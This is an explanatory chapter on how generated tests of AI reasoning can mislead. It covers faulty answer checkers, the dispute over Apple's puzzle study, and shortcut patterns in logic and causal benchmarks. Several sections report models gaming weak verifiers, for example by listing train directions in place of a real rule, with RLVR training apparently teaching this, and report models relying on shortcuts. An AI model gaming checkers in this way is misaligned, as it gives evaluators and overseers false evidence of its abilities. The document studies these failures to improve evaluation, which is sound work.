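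A program can also pass its tests without being correct. Ray graded 20 short programs, 16 of them wrong. A checker that ran only the tests visible to the model, or accepted any program that printed the expected text, passed all 20. A checker that used hidden tests and checked the program's return value passed only the four correct ones.

### An audit of four widely used checkers

For tests with mathematical answers, evaluators often use an existing checker. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four of them without needing anyone to label answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction in another standard form. A checker that rejects such a variant has made a false rejection. Other rewrites changed the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a number, and these exposed false acceptances. The audit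 produced 307,420 verdicts.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers on which it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade (text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, setting for plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

LaTeX is the standard typesetting language for mathematics. The cascade accepted every equivalent answer it judged, so all its errors in this column came from crashes and similar failures. Math-Verify always returned a verdict but rejected many right answers. Failures to return a verdict and wrong rejections need different fixes, and a single error rate would not distinguish them.

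Each checker's percentage covers only the forms it is supposed to handle, so the number of variants ranges from 22,953 for one checker to 31,266 for two others, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The percentages therefore don't rank the checkers exactly. The two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of a common set of 31,266 variants, so a score can depend heavily on a setting that few evaluators report.

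Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejections by Math-Verify's default setting, and Xin concludes that simple text cleaning matters more than parsing difficult mathematics. But the share is that high partly because about half of the variants in the audit were whitespace or punctuation changes. The setting rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the much rarer variants of answers that are sets, so set variants matter just as much to an evaluator whose task asks for sets. Xin also notes that models don't produce the different variants at equal rates, so the audit doesn't show how many points any model would lose.

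The cascade also made a serious false acceptance. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01% of the right answer:

|reply − answer| ≤ 0.0001 × answer.

If the right answer is 9,000, the allowed error is 0.9, so the cascade rejects 9,001. If the right answer is 10,000, the allowed error is 1, so the cascade accepts 10,001. Xin found that the cascade accepted none of the off-by-one answers below 10,000 and all of those from 10,000 upwards. In a counting test, this bug would make larger problems look easier.

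Most generated tests can avoid these problems because the evaluator chooses the form of the answer. Whole numbers need no tolerance, and a program can compare fractions exactly. Measurements and other decimals need a tolerance, which should depend on the precision the question requires.

### Answers that pass without solving the task

A checker can apply its rules correctly and still accept an answer that misses the point of the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains' cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many rules can be right, so the obvious checker tests whether the rule gives every train in the puzzle its correct direction.

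Some models listed the answers instead (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on). Such a list passes the check but doesn't classify any other train. GPT-5 once wrote its list as a rule that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that particular car, and so on.

Isomorphic Perturbation Testing checks for this by giving every train and car a new name, leaving their properties unchanged, and applying the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because those names no longer appear in the puzzle.

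GPT-5-nano gave answers that passed the first check but failed after renaming in 368 of the 1,000 puzzles, while GPT-5 did so in 4. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5-nano found a genuine rule 3% of the time and GPT-5 50% of the time. If the checker had tested only the directions, GPT-5-nano would have scored about 77% on these puzzles and GPT-5 still about 50%, so the much weaker model would have ranked higher.

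GPT-5-mini listed cases in none of the puzzles at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because none of the models trained without it produced such lists. The comparison is suggestive, but the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR produced no lists.

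Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with the simple checker and one with the renaming check. From about step 250, the first copy's reward from the simple checker exceeded its score under the renaming check, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. The second copy's gap stayed near zero. This was one pair of runs on one type of puzzle, but it shows that a model trained with a weak checker can learn to list cases.

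Gupta and Joshi report an even larger effect on arithmetic tasks built with Reasoning Gym. A model trained with a checker that also rewarded wrong replies containing the word "python" got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. An evaluator who publishes a checker should therefore expect developers to train on its mistakes.

Renaming doesn't catch every such answer. A model could describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of properties, and that description would still be true after the names changed. Testing the rule on new trains would catch this, but it could also reject a reasonable rule that fits all the examples but differs from the generator's own. To prevent that, the generator would need to supply enough examples to rule out the alternatives, or the prompt would have to ask for the shortest rule.

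### Rubrics filled in from the generator's data

Some tasks require a report with several findings instead of a single answer. An evaluator can grade these with a rubric, a list of criteria that each pass or fail. Writing a new rubric by hand for every generated instance would defeat the purpose of the generator, but the generator can fill in a template:

> Does the report give a median of {median} for clinic {name}, to within {tolerance}?

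The generator creates the data, so it can calculate each clinic's median and write a criterion for it. The rubric therefore always matches the instance. The evaluator can give harder steps more weight, and can group the criteria to see whether a model failed at reading the data or at drawing conclusions. However, if the generator calculates a median wrongly, the rubric will contain the same error.

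A language model usually decides whether the report meets each criterion, since a program can't easily read free text. This loses the main advantage of a generated test, which is that a computation settles every grade. A checker's errors distort scores much as wrong reference answers do, but with two separate rates: the share r of right answers that it rejects and the share f of wrong ones that it accepts. A model with a true accuracy of a scores

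a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

Gupta and Joshi report these error rates from one study on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker had r = 10.4% and f = 0, and a language model had r = 16.2% and f = 33.6%. With the rule-based checker, models with true accuracies of 80% and 40% would score 72% and 36%. With the language model as judge, they would score 74% and 54%, so the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 20. (This assumes that the error rates are the same for both models, which is unlikely if one of them writes more persuasively.)

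In another study in the review, judges made fewer errors when grading against rubrics. Even a weak judge wrongly passed 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones. Criteria that state the exact number should be easier still to judge, but some judges have approved a reply that consisted only of a colon. Adding more judges may not help much, because their mistakes overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

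The evaluator can usually reduce the judge's role by asking for all numerical findings in a table or small file, which a program can check against the same generated values. The judge then handles only criteria that depend on the text, such as whether the report mentions a flaw in the data. The evaluator should compare a sample of those verdicts with a person's, including verdicts on reports with planted errors.

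### A test suite for the checker

Before grading any model, the evaluator should run the checker on replies with known verdicts. For the race puzzle, these could include:

| Type of reply | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | "Final answer: Dee, Ana, Cal, Ben" | Accept |
| Valid in another form | The same names in lower case, with a full stop | Accept |
| Wrong | "Final answer: Dee, Ana, Ben, Cal" | Reject |
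| Malformed | An empty reply, or an answer with only three names | Reject and record a format failure |
| Adversarial | All 24 orders, two different final answers, or a copy of the clues | Reject |

If the task allows puzzles with more than one solution, the suite also needs a puzzle of that kind, such as the race without its last clue, and the checker must accept every solution to it.

A program can produce most of these replies for thousands of instances. It can rewrite the reference answer in equivalent forms, as Xin did, and use a solver to find a second solution. For wrong answers, it can change one element of the reference answer and confirm with separate code that the result breaks a rule. A second valid grid would have exposed the fault in `survo`. A single wrong answer would have exposed the one in `game_of_life_halting`, and an illegal move added to a correct plan would have exposed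 the one in `boxnet`. The suite should cover every difficulty level, because errors like the one at 10,000 appear only with large answers.

A checker's results need three categories: accepted, rejected and no verdict. Ray ran 80 faulty tool calls through jsonschema, a program that checks the structure of JSON. The program couldn't read any of them, so although it accepted none, the experiment doesn't show whether it can detect a faulty call.

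A crash must never earn credit, so the safest design starts every grade at zero and changes it only after the checker has finished and explicitly accepted the answer. The checker should run in a separate process with a time limit, so that a reply containing an endless loop or an enormous number can't stop the whole test. *Reasoning Core* also records checker failures separately from wrong answers. When the checker fails, the evaluator should fix it and grade the saved reply again, because the model's answer may have been right.

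## A disputed case: the puzzle experiments in "The Illusion of Thinking"

A checker can enforce every rule of a puzzle and still produce misleading scores if the puzzle is impossible or the answer is too long to write. Critics raised both objections to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a well-known study from Apple. It reported that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, lost almost all their accuracy once puzzles passed a certain size. Some of the puzzles were impossible, but the models began to fail on smaller ones, which had solutions short enough to write out.

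### Four puzzles and their simulators

The study used four classic puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap, and have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the gap or jump over one checker of the other colour.
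- **River Crossing:** actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange two stacks of blocks into one stack in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Each puzzle has one difficulty setting, its size n.

| Puzzle | What n counts | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
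|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2^n − 1 moves | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Actor-agent pairs | Grows roughly in line with n | 3 pairs (11 crossings) |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Grows roughly in line with n | By 30 blocks |

The models had to list every move. A simulator then carried out the moves in order, checked that each was legal and compared the final position with the goal. This was the right kind of checker because three pairs can cross the river in 486 different ways, even using the fewest possible crossings.

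Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both scored close to zero. The reasoning models also used fewer tokens to reason as the puzzles approached the size where the models failed, although they mostly had plenty left.

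These puzzles lack one of the main advantages of a generated test, which is that changing the seed gives a new instance. Each size has exactly one instance, so all 25 attempts at a given size were at the same puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues list avoiding contamination as a strength of their puzzles, but they also accept that the models' training data probably includes standard solutions.

The prompts also contain complete solutions to some of the smallest puzzles: Tower of Hanoi with three disks, Checker Jumping with one checker of each colour, and River Crossing with two pairs. A model can solve these by copying. In River Crossing, accuracy had mostly collapsed at three pairs, one size above the example in the prompt, so there is little evidence that the models could solve that puzzle at all.

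### The impossible River Crossing puzzles

The boat held two people in puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people in all larger ones. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, gives the smallest boat that works:

- two seats for two or three pairs
- three seats for four or five pairs
- four seats for six or more pairs

The study's puzzles were therefore solvable up to five pairs and impossible from six pairs upwards.

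Efimova's version has husbands and wives instead of agents and actors, but the rules are the same. The proof lists every position that people can reach from the start and shows that the goal is not among them. For six pairs and three seats, there are only 17 such positions if we ignore which actor or agent is which. A short argument shows why three seats stop being enough:

1. When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent. The boat can then take either one complete pair or all the agents on its bank, if they fit.
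2. The first boat to bring agents across holds at most three of them, so at most three pairs are then on the far bank. Someone has to bring the boat back, which means returning at least one pair's agent and leaving at most two pairs across. After that, each round trip takes one pair over and brings one back, so the number doesn't grow.
3. The last agents on the starting bank have to leave together, so there can be at most three of them. With at most two agents already across, the total can't exceed five.

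With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can return. Each round trip therefore moves one more pair to the far side, so any number of pairs can get across.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), the best-known criticism of this error, compared the scoring to penalising a solver for correctly reporting that a formula has no solution. "C. Opus" is Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. The Decoder reports that Alex Lawsen later explained that the reply was a joke full of errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying he intended "obvious satire". The reply's objection to River Crossing is still correct, because it rests on Efimova's proof.

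In a revised version of their study, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain that these puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the structure and makes them less suitable for testing planning. They understate the problem, since the removed puzzles had no solution as posed. A solver would have found this quickly, because six pairs and a boat can be arranged on two banks in only 2^13 = 8,192 ways, including illegal arrangements.

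Their main defence is that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. This is a fair answer, because the failure at three pairs doesn't depend on the impossible puzzles. But the zeros from six pairs upwards are not evidence about the models, so the study has no valid River Crossing results beyond five pairs.

### Whether the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long

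To move n disks, a player moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest one, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which works out to 2^n − 1. The table assumes each move takes about 10 tokens to write.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
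| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A list for 15 disks is about five times as long as the 64,000 tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write.

Opus and Lawsen went further and calculated that 64,000 tokens allow only 7 or 8 disks, which would match the reported collapse. But their formula squares the number of moves, as if the model had to write out the whole list again at every move. The prompt asked for a complete list with each solution the model considered and another in the final answer. If the model writes two lists, 8 disks take about 5,100 tokens and 11 disks take about 41,000, which leaves room for other reasoning, while 12 disks take about 82,000 and exceed the limit.

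The token limit can therefore explain failures at about 12 disks or more, but not the collapse at 8. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 from their revised version, and should probably have removed 12 as well.

They also point out that the models made mistakes early. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks, around move 100 of 1,023. A model whose only problem was running out of space for its answer would have made correct moves until the list stopped.

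Models may also choose not to write a long list. Opus and Lawsen cite a test by a Twitter user in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sees the drop in the amount of working on large puzzles as good judgement, because writing out thousands of moves is error-prone. This may well explain part of the drop, but it doesn't explain wrong moves near the start of a list.

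### Knowing the method and carrying it out

A sudden collapse in accuracy doesn't have to mean that a model's reasoning suddenly breaks down. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

p^(2^n − 1).

With p = 99%, this gives a 73% chance of a complete solution for 5 disks, 28% for 7, 8% for 8 and 0.003% for 10. The success rate falls steeply even though the model is equally reliable at every move.

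But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle almost perfectly. If its success rate there was 95%, it made an error on about 0.2% of moves. At that rate it would have solved the 8-disk puzzle about 66% of the time, but it did worse. It must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzles, perhaps because it had memorised solutions to the small ones.

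Randomness in how models choose their words doesn't seem to be the cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable next token, it failed at 8 disks. With the usual random sampling, it succeeded in 18.2% of attempts at that size.

Opus and Lawsen changed the answer format, asking several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, although they ran too few trials for a reliable figure. This suggests that the models know the method. But the same short textbook program works for any number of disks, so asking for it removes most of the difficulty along with the length problem.

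Shojaee and colleagues did the reverse by giving the models the algorithm while still asking for every move. Accuracy hardly changed, and the collapse came at about the same size. The results of the two experiments are compatible. If a model already knows the algorithm, seeing it again won't help much, and the hard part is carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

The same experiment on Checker Jumping is weaker evidence because the algorithm in the prompt is a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows this algorithm still has to find the solution, although Shojaee and colleagues describe the experiment as testing only whether models can execute prescribed steps.

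The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends the study in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. He regards its conclusion as basically correct and as further evidence that language models struggle when problems differ from those they were trained on. That could explain the failures on River Crossing. It fits Tower of Hanoi less well because that puzzle and its solution are familiar, and unreliable execution seems a better explanation there.

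The number of moves is also a poor measure for comparing different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing with three pairs it usually went wrong by the fourth crossing. In Tower of Hanoi, the smallest disk moves every second turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and the moves in between are forced. River Crossing has no rule that simple. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move solution still requires far less search than a 255-move one, and they suspect that the models had seen few River Crossing examples. They now use size to track how models perform within each puzzle, not to compare puzzles.

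### A replication with solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested two of the puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 trials per setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. Each reply could be short, but the model still failed consistently with about 8 disks or more.

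This is good evidence that the length of a single reply was not the main problem. It doesn't show whether the failures came from poor planning or accumulated slips, because one wrong move anywhere still failed the whole trial. Continuing from the middle of a puzzle may also be harder than writing out a familiar list from the beginning.

In another version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. They did worse and began to struggle at 4 disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, so a test that checked only whether moves were legal would have missed the failure.

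For River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable settings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across. This is weak evidence against the Apple result because the boat held four people, which lets the model repeat one routine in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings and almost no search. The hardest setting was five pairs with a boat for three, followed by four pairs with the same boat. Few plans work in either.

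Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the original failures were due to impossible puzzles. Their results don't support this for the failures at three pairs, because puzzles of that size were solvable in both studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with them, but the models in the Apple study struggled, so the difference is probably due to the models. The replication does show that failure at three pairs is not a general limit of reasoning models, and that adding pairs doesn't necessarily make the puzzle harder.

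They also say that puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat have more solutions and are easier to solve, but by the condition they state earlier in the same paper, those puzzles cannot be solved.

### Results for newer models

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's four (they left out Blocks World). Programs checked every answer against the rules. The results for those three puzzles were:

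- **Tower of Hanoi:** every model passed the first two levels. At the fourth, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided a complete collapse.
- **River Crossing:** GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable throughout, while the other four models often failed from the second level onwards.
- **Checker Jumping:** several models failed at the second level. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest.

Across all the puzzles, GPT-5 Pro answered correctly about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Newer models had therefore improved a lot on River Crossing but still had trouble with long lists of moves.

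The study describes its levels by difficulty, not by the number of disks or pairs, so its results can't show whether GPT-5 Pro solved puzzles with more than 8 disks. It also doesn't report checking that each River Crossing puzzle had a solution. But if at least one model passed every level, every level must have been solvable, because the checker accepts only complete legal plans.

The length problem from the Apple study may also affect these results. Utsho and colleagues record a "collapse" when a model gives no complete, readable answer within its token budget, and they did not raise the budget for harder levels. GPT-5 Pro, the strongest model overall, collapsed at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle whose answers grow fastest. It may have failed to track the disks correctly, but it may also have run out of tokens or declined to write out the list of moves.

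The published checker for Checker Jumping also omits part of a rule. It confirms that a jumping piece passes over another piece but, unlike Apple's simulator, doesn't check that the two have different colours. The omission is harmless in this puzzle because jumping over a piece of the same colour always leads to a dead end.

The best models of December 2026 are well ahead of all six models in this study, so its results don't show how current models would do on the same puzzles. A new test should state the number of disks or pairs at each level.

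## Finding patterns that reveal the answer without solving the task

The puzzles in the Apple study asked for every move, so a model was very unlikely to solve a large one by luck. Many generated tests ask only for a yes or no, a number or one of several options, and a model can often predict these from a pattern in the text, called a shortcut. Shortcuts are a different problem from answers that exploit a weak checker, because an answer predicted from a shortcut can be correct, and even a perfect checker has to accept it.

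### How a generator creates shortcuts

Many shortcuts come from small decisions in the generator's code:

- **Unequal answer frequencies.** If 70% of the answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" scores 70%.
- **The position of the right option.** The code may write the right option first and forget to shuffle.
- **The way wrong options are made.** Suppose the right finishing order is Dee, Ana, Cal, Ben, and each of three wrong options swaps two neighbours. Taking the most common name in each position across the four options then gives the right order.
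- **Text length.** If the generator makes a puzzle unsolvable by adding a contradictory clue, the unsolvable puzzles have one more clue than the others.
- **The place of the decisive fact.** One recipe for logic puzzles adds clues until only one solution fits. The last clue added is always needed, so a generator that prints the clues in that order shows the model where to look.

The choice of question can let a model answer correctly without solving the puzzle. The race generator that draws four true clues about four runners can make 119 usable puzzles for any given finishing order. If the question is "Who finished first?", a clue gives the winner directly in 46 of them. In the other 73, a model can pick a runner whom no clue places behind anyone else, and guess if there are two. This rule gets 92% of the questions right without working out the order, compared with 25% for guessing. Asking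 for the full order removes this shortcut.

Wrong options written by a language model can also reveal the answer. GooseReason, a large training set, hides part of a human-written passage and has a language model write the wrong options, so only the right option comes from the original text. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) tests whether simple classifiers can pick out the original using five features that don't depend on meaning, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Finding such a pattern doesn't prove that models use it.

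### SimpleLogic: near-perfect scores without the right method

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a shortcut can distort a result. It introduces SimpleLogic, a family of logic problems. Each problem lists some facts ("Alice is smart"), some rules ("If Alice is smart and cautious, then Alice is sad") and one statement, and the model must decide whether the statement follows. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, and each rule has one to three conditions. A problem's depth, from 0 to 6, is roughly the number of steps in its shortest proof.

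The researchers generated these problems in two ways:

- **Rules first:** draw random facts and rules, pick a statement at random, and compute whether it follows.
- **Labels first:** decide at random which statements are true, then draw facts and rules that agree with those labels.

Both methods can produce any problem in the family, but with different probabilities. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each method, spread evenly over the seven depths, and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

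| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

An evaluator who tested BERT only on new instances from the same generator would have concluded that it could reason. A model that had learned the logic would do well on both sets, because the logic is the same.

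Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that each layer carried out one step of the proof, and this version solved every problem up to depth 10, so lack of capacity can't explain the failure. Training on both kinds of data didn't fix the failure. BERT then scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture but 55.2% on a third set, made by changing the labels-first method slightly so that problems had more alternative proofs.

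### Why some shortcuts belong to the problem

One pattern BERT used was the number of rules. Adding a rule can supply a missing step in a proof, and it can never make a provable statement unprovable. When the rules are random, a statement is therefore more likely to be provable in a problem with more rules. In the rules-first data, about 50% of statements were provable in problems with 38 rules, compared with 93% in problems with 80 rules.

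This pattern follows from the logic, not from a bug in the generator. Zhang and colleagues found it in both data sets and in problems drawn uniformly. But its exact form depends on how the generator draws the rules, so a model that relies on it does worse on data from another generator.

To stop the rule count from predicting the answer, the researchers discarded instances until half of the statements were provable at every number of rules, for problems with up to 80 rules. BERT trained on this balanced data scored 68.1% at depth 6 on the labels-first problems, compared with 57.3% when trained on the original data. BERT trained on the original data scored 95.5% at depth 6 on the original problems and 88.3% on the balanced ones. The researchers attribute this drop entirely to BERT's use of the rule count. Part of it probably has another cause, because BERT trained on balanced data also scored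 2.6 points lower on the balanced problems than on the original ones. The balanced problems may be harder.

Balancing one feature leaves the others, and balancing several at once soon becomes expensive. If a share p of the problems with some feature are provable, and p is more than half, the evaluator has to discard provable ones until they make up only half. Only a share 2(1 − p) of the problems remains, so the generator has to make

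k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems as the evaluator wants to keep. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, about 91% of the statements are provable, so k is about 5.5. Fixing the average length of the rules as well raises the share to 97.5% and k to 20. If the number of rules is also fixed at 58, the share is 99.1% and k is about 56. These are only three of many possible features.

### Whether the BERT result still holds

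This still holds for small models that have to answer immediately, but not for good reasoning models that can write out their working. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) gave both kinds of SimpleLogic problem to open models with about 30 billion parameters. With written reasoning, Qwen 3 got more than 90% right on both. When the models had to answer immediately, accuracy fell to about 50% on labels-first problems from depth 2 onwards, and below 70% on rules-first problems beyond depth 2.

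The Qwen 3 test only partly repeats the BERT experiment, because nobody trained Qwen 3 on one kind of problem and tested it on the other. Vompa and Tammet did that with their own small models, which they trained on rules-first problems. At depth 6, a typical eight-layer model that answered without writing out its reasoning scored 95% on rules-first problems and 62% on labels-first ones. The gap remained even though the training data included measures against shortcuts. Much deeper models, with up to 128 layers, were almost as accurate on labels-first problems as models that wrote out their reasoning.

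So current models can use the step-by-step method. But a model that can solve a problem properly may still use a shortcut when one is available, and some training rewards it for doing so.

### Right numbers from the wrong steps

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model earns the same reward for a right answer whether it used a shortcut or a correct method. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied this with two tasks.

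The first task is activity scheduling. The model gets a list of start and end times and has to find the largest set of activities that don't overlap. The standard method sorts the activities by end time, then goes down the list and takes each one that starts after the last chosen one has ended. The second task is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. For example, the longest increasing subsequence of 797, 476, 335, 452, 606 is 335, 452, 606, with length 3.

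Every instance had exactly one best solution, so the researchers could grade the reported number and the chosen items separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on lists of certain lengths and tested it on lists of other lengths. For each test problem, they took the model's most common answer across 256 replies.

| Task and reward | Right number | Right items |
|---|---|---|
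| Scheduling, before training | 24% | 0.4% |
| Scheduling, reward for the number | 68% | 34% |
| Scheduling, reward for the exact items | 74% | 72% |
| Subsequence, reward for the exact items | 63% | 42% |

An evaluator who asked only for the number would have scored the second model in the table at 68%, but the model found the right activities only half as often as it gave the right number. Rewarding only the number had a more visible effect on the subsequence task, where after a few updates the model stopped writing out its working and gave just the answer.

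A model's written steps can also be misleading. After training on exact items, the scheduling model usually began with a list of activities that looked sorted by end time, as the standard method requires. The list was completely right in only 2% of cases, though the final schedule was right far more often. A partly sorted list may have helped, but the model can't have been following the standard method reliably.

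Alam and Rastogi also tried to predict the model's answers on the subsequence task from simple features of the list, such as its length, its range and the number of increases. These features explained almost none of the variation in the untrained model's answers, but 74% to 87% of the variation in the trained models' answers. The researchers take this as a sign that training strengthened simple rules of thumb. They may be right, but the features also include the results of approximate methods for finding the subsequence and data from an exact method, so the answers of a model that always gave the right length would be easy to predict too. The gap between how often the models get the length right and how often they get the items right is stronger evidence. Most of these results come from one small model, so they show what RLVR can do, not what it did to the leading models of 2026.

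### A causal test that barely needs the causes

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on much stronger models. It audited CLADDER, a widely used generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which factors influence which, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Current reasoning models regularly get more than 90% right.

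For many of CLADDER's questions about the effect of an action, a model can almost always get the right answer by comparing the first two probabilities and noticing whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the text contains seven probabilities. To answer properly, a model has to use the description of the factors, because a third factor could influence both the action and the outcome. For example, if the outcome occurs in 30% of cases without the action and 60% with it, the action may still not cause the increase.

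The team trained a random forest, a predictor that combines many small decision trees, on surface features of the questions. It got 87% right across all ten question types, and 100% on one of them. When the team deleted the background and the description of the factors from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

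The experiments don't establish Clarke and colleagues' conclusion that the models have probably learned CLADDER's patterns from copies in their training data. A model that has never seen CLADDER might also compare the two probabilities when the description is missing, and use the description when it is there. Both methods give nearly the same answers, so we can't tell from a high score which one a model used.

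The team also tried CounterBench, a separate test with similar questions. The leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to chance, while the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1%. The researchers see this as evidence that the models' skill doesn't transfer. But the random forest's score suggests that CounterBench also has surface patterns, and it is odd for several strong models to score almost exactly at chance. An evaluator who got this result should first check the reference answers and the wording of the questions.

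Earlier checks had missed CLADDER's problems, because a check can find only the kind of pattern it looks for. CLADDER replaced the nouns with nonsense words, and scores were essentially unchanged. A later analysis rated it among the tests least open to shortcuts.

### DecisionPivot: cases that differ in one fact

*DecisionPivot*, published in October 2026, takes a more thorough approach. It tests "decision models", which read a case and give a probability for each of a fixed set of options, such as allowing or denying a request. Its generated part has 13 task families with 600 instances each, and a second part draws on 35 public test sets.

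Most of the generated instances come in groups whose members differ only in one fact that decides the answer. In one pair, a product has to cost less than 500.84 Swedish kronor including shipping, and its price without shipping is 476.80. With a shipping fee of 24.03, the total is 500.83, so the answer is yes. With a fee of 24.05, it is 500.85, so the answer is no. A model that ignores the fee gives the same answer to both and gets one of them wrong.

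For each family, someone who had not read the generator wrote a separate solver, and its answers matched all 600 reference answers. At least two people also read every instance.

#### What the partial-input probes found

The team then trained simple predictors that saw only part of each instance: the options, the question and options, the length of the text, the number of lines, or the words of the case without their order. All scored near chance. In the yes-or-no families, none scored above 52.7%. In a family with five options, the predictor that saw only the options scored 21.3%, compared with 20% for guessing.

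The failure of predictors based on words and length is only weak evidence that the test has no shortcuts. Two cases that differ by one number have almost the same words and length, so these predictors had little chance of succeeding even if other shortcuts existed. Rules that correctly use part of the information in each case did much better.

One family asks the model whether a proposed call to a software tool is correct for a user's request, given the tool's schema (a formal description of what it accepts). A rule that compares the call with the schema and ignores the request gets 91.7% right. The family's design explains this score, because half of the 600 calls are correct and the other 300 contain six kinds of error, 50 of each. A rule that accepts every correct call and misses only one kind of error therefore gets 550 of 600 right, or 91.7%. It would also get both members right in 250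 of the 300 pairs, so scoring by group wouldn't expose it.

Scoring by group works very well in another family, where the model reads two versions of an agreement and some facts, and has to say whether the change in wording affects the outcome. A reader who ignores the facts gets 66.7% of the instances right but only 1 of 201 complete groups.

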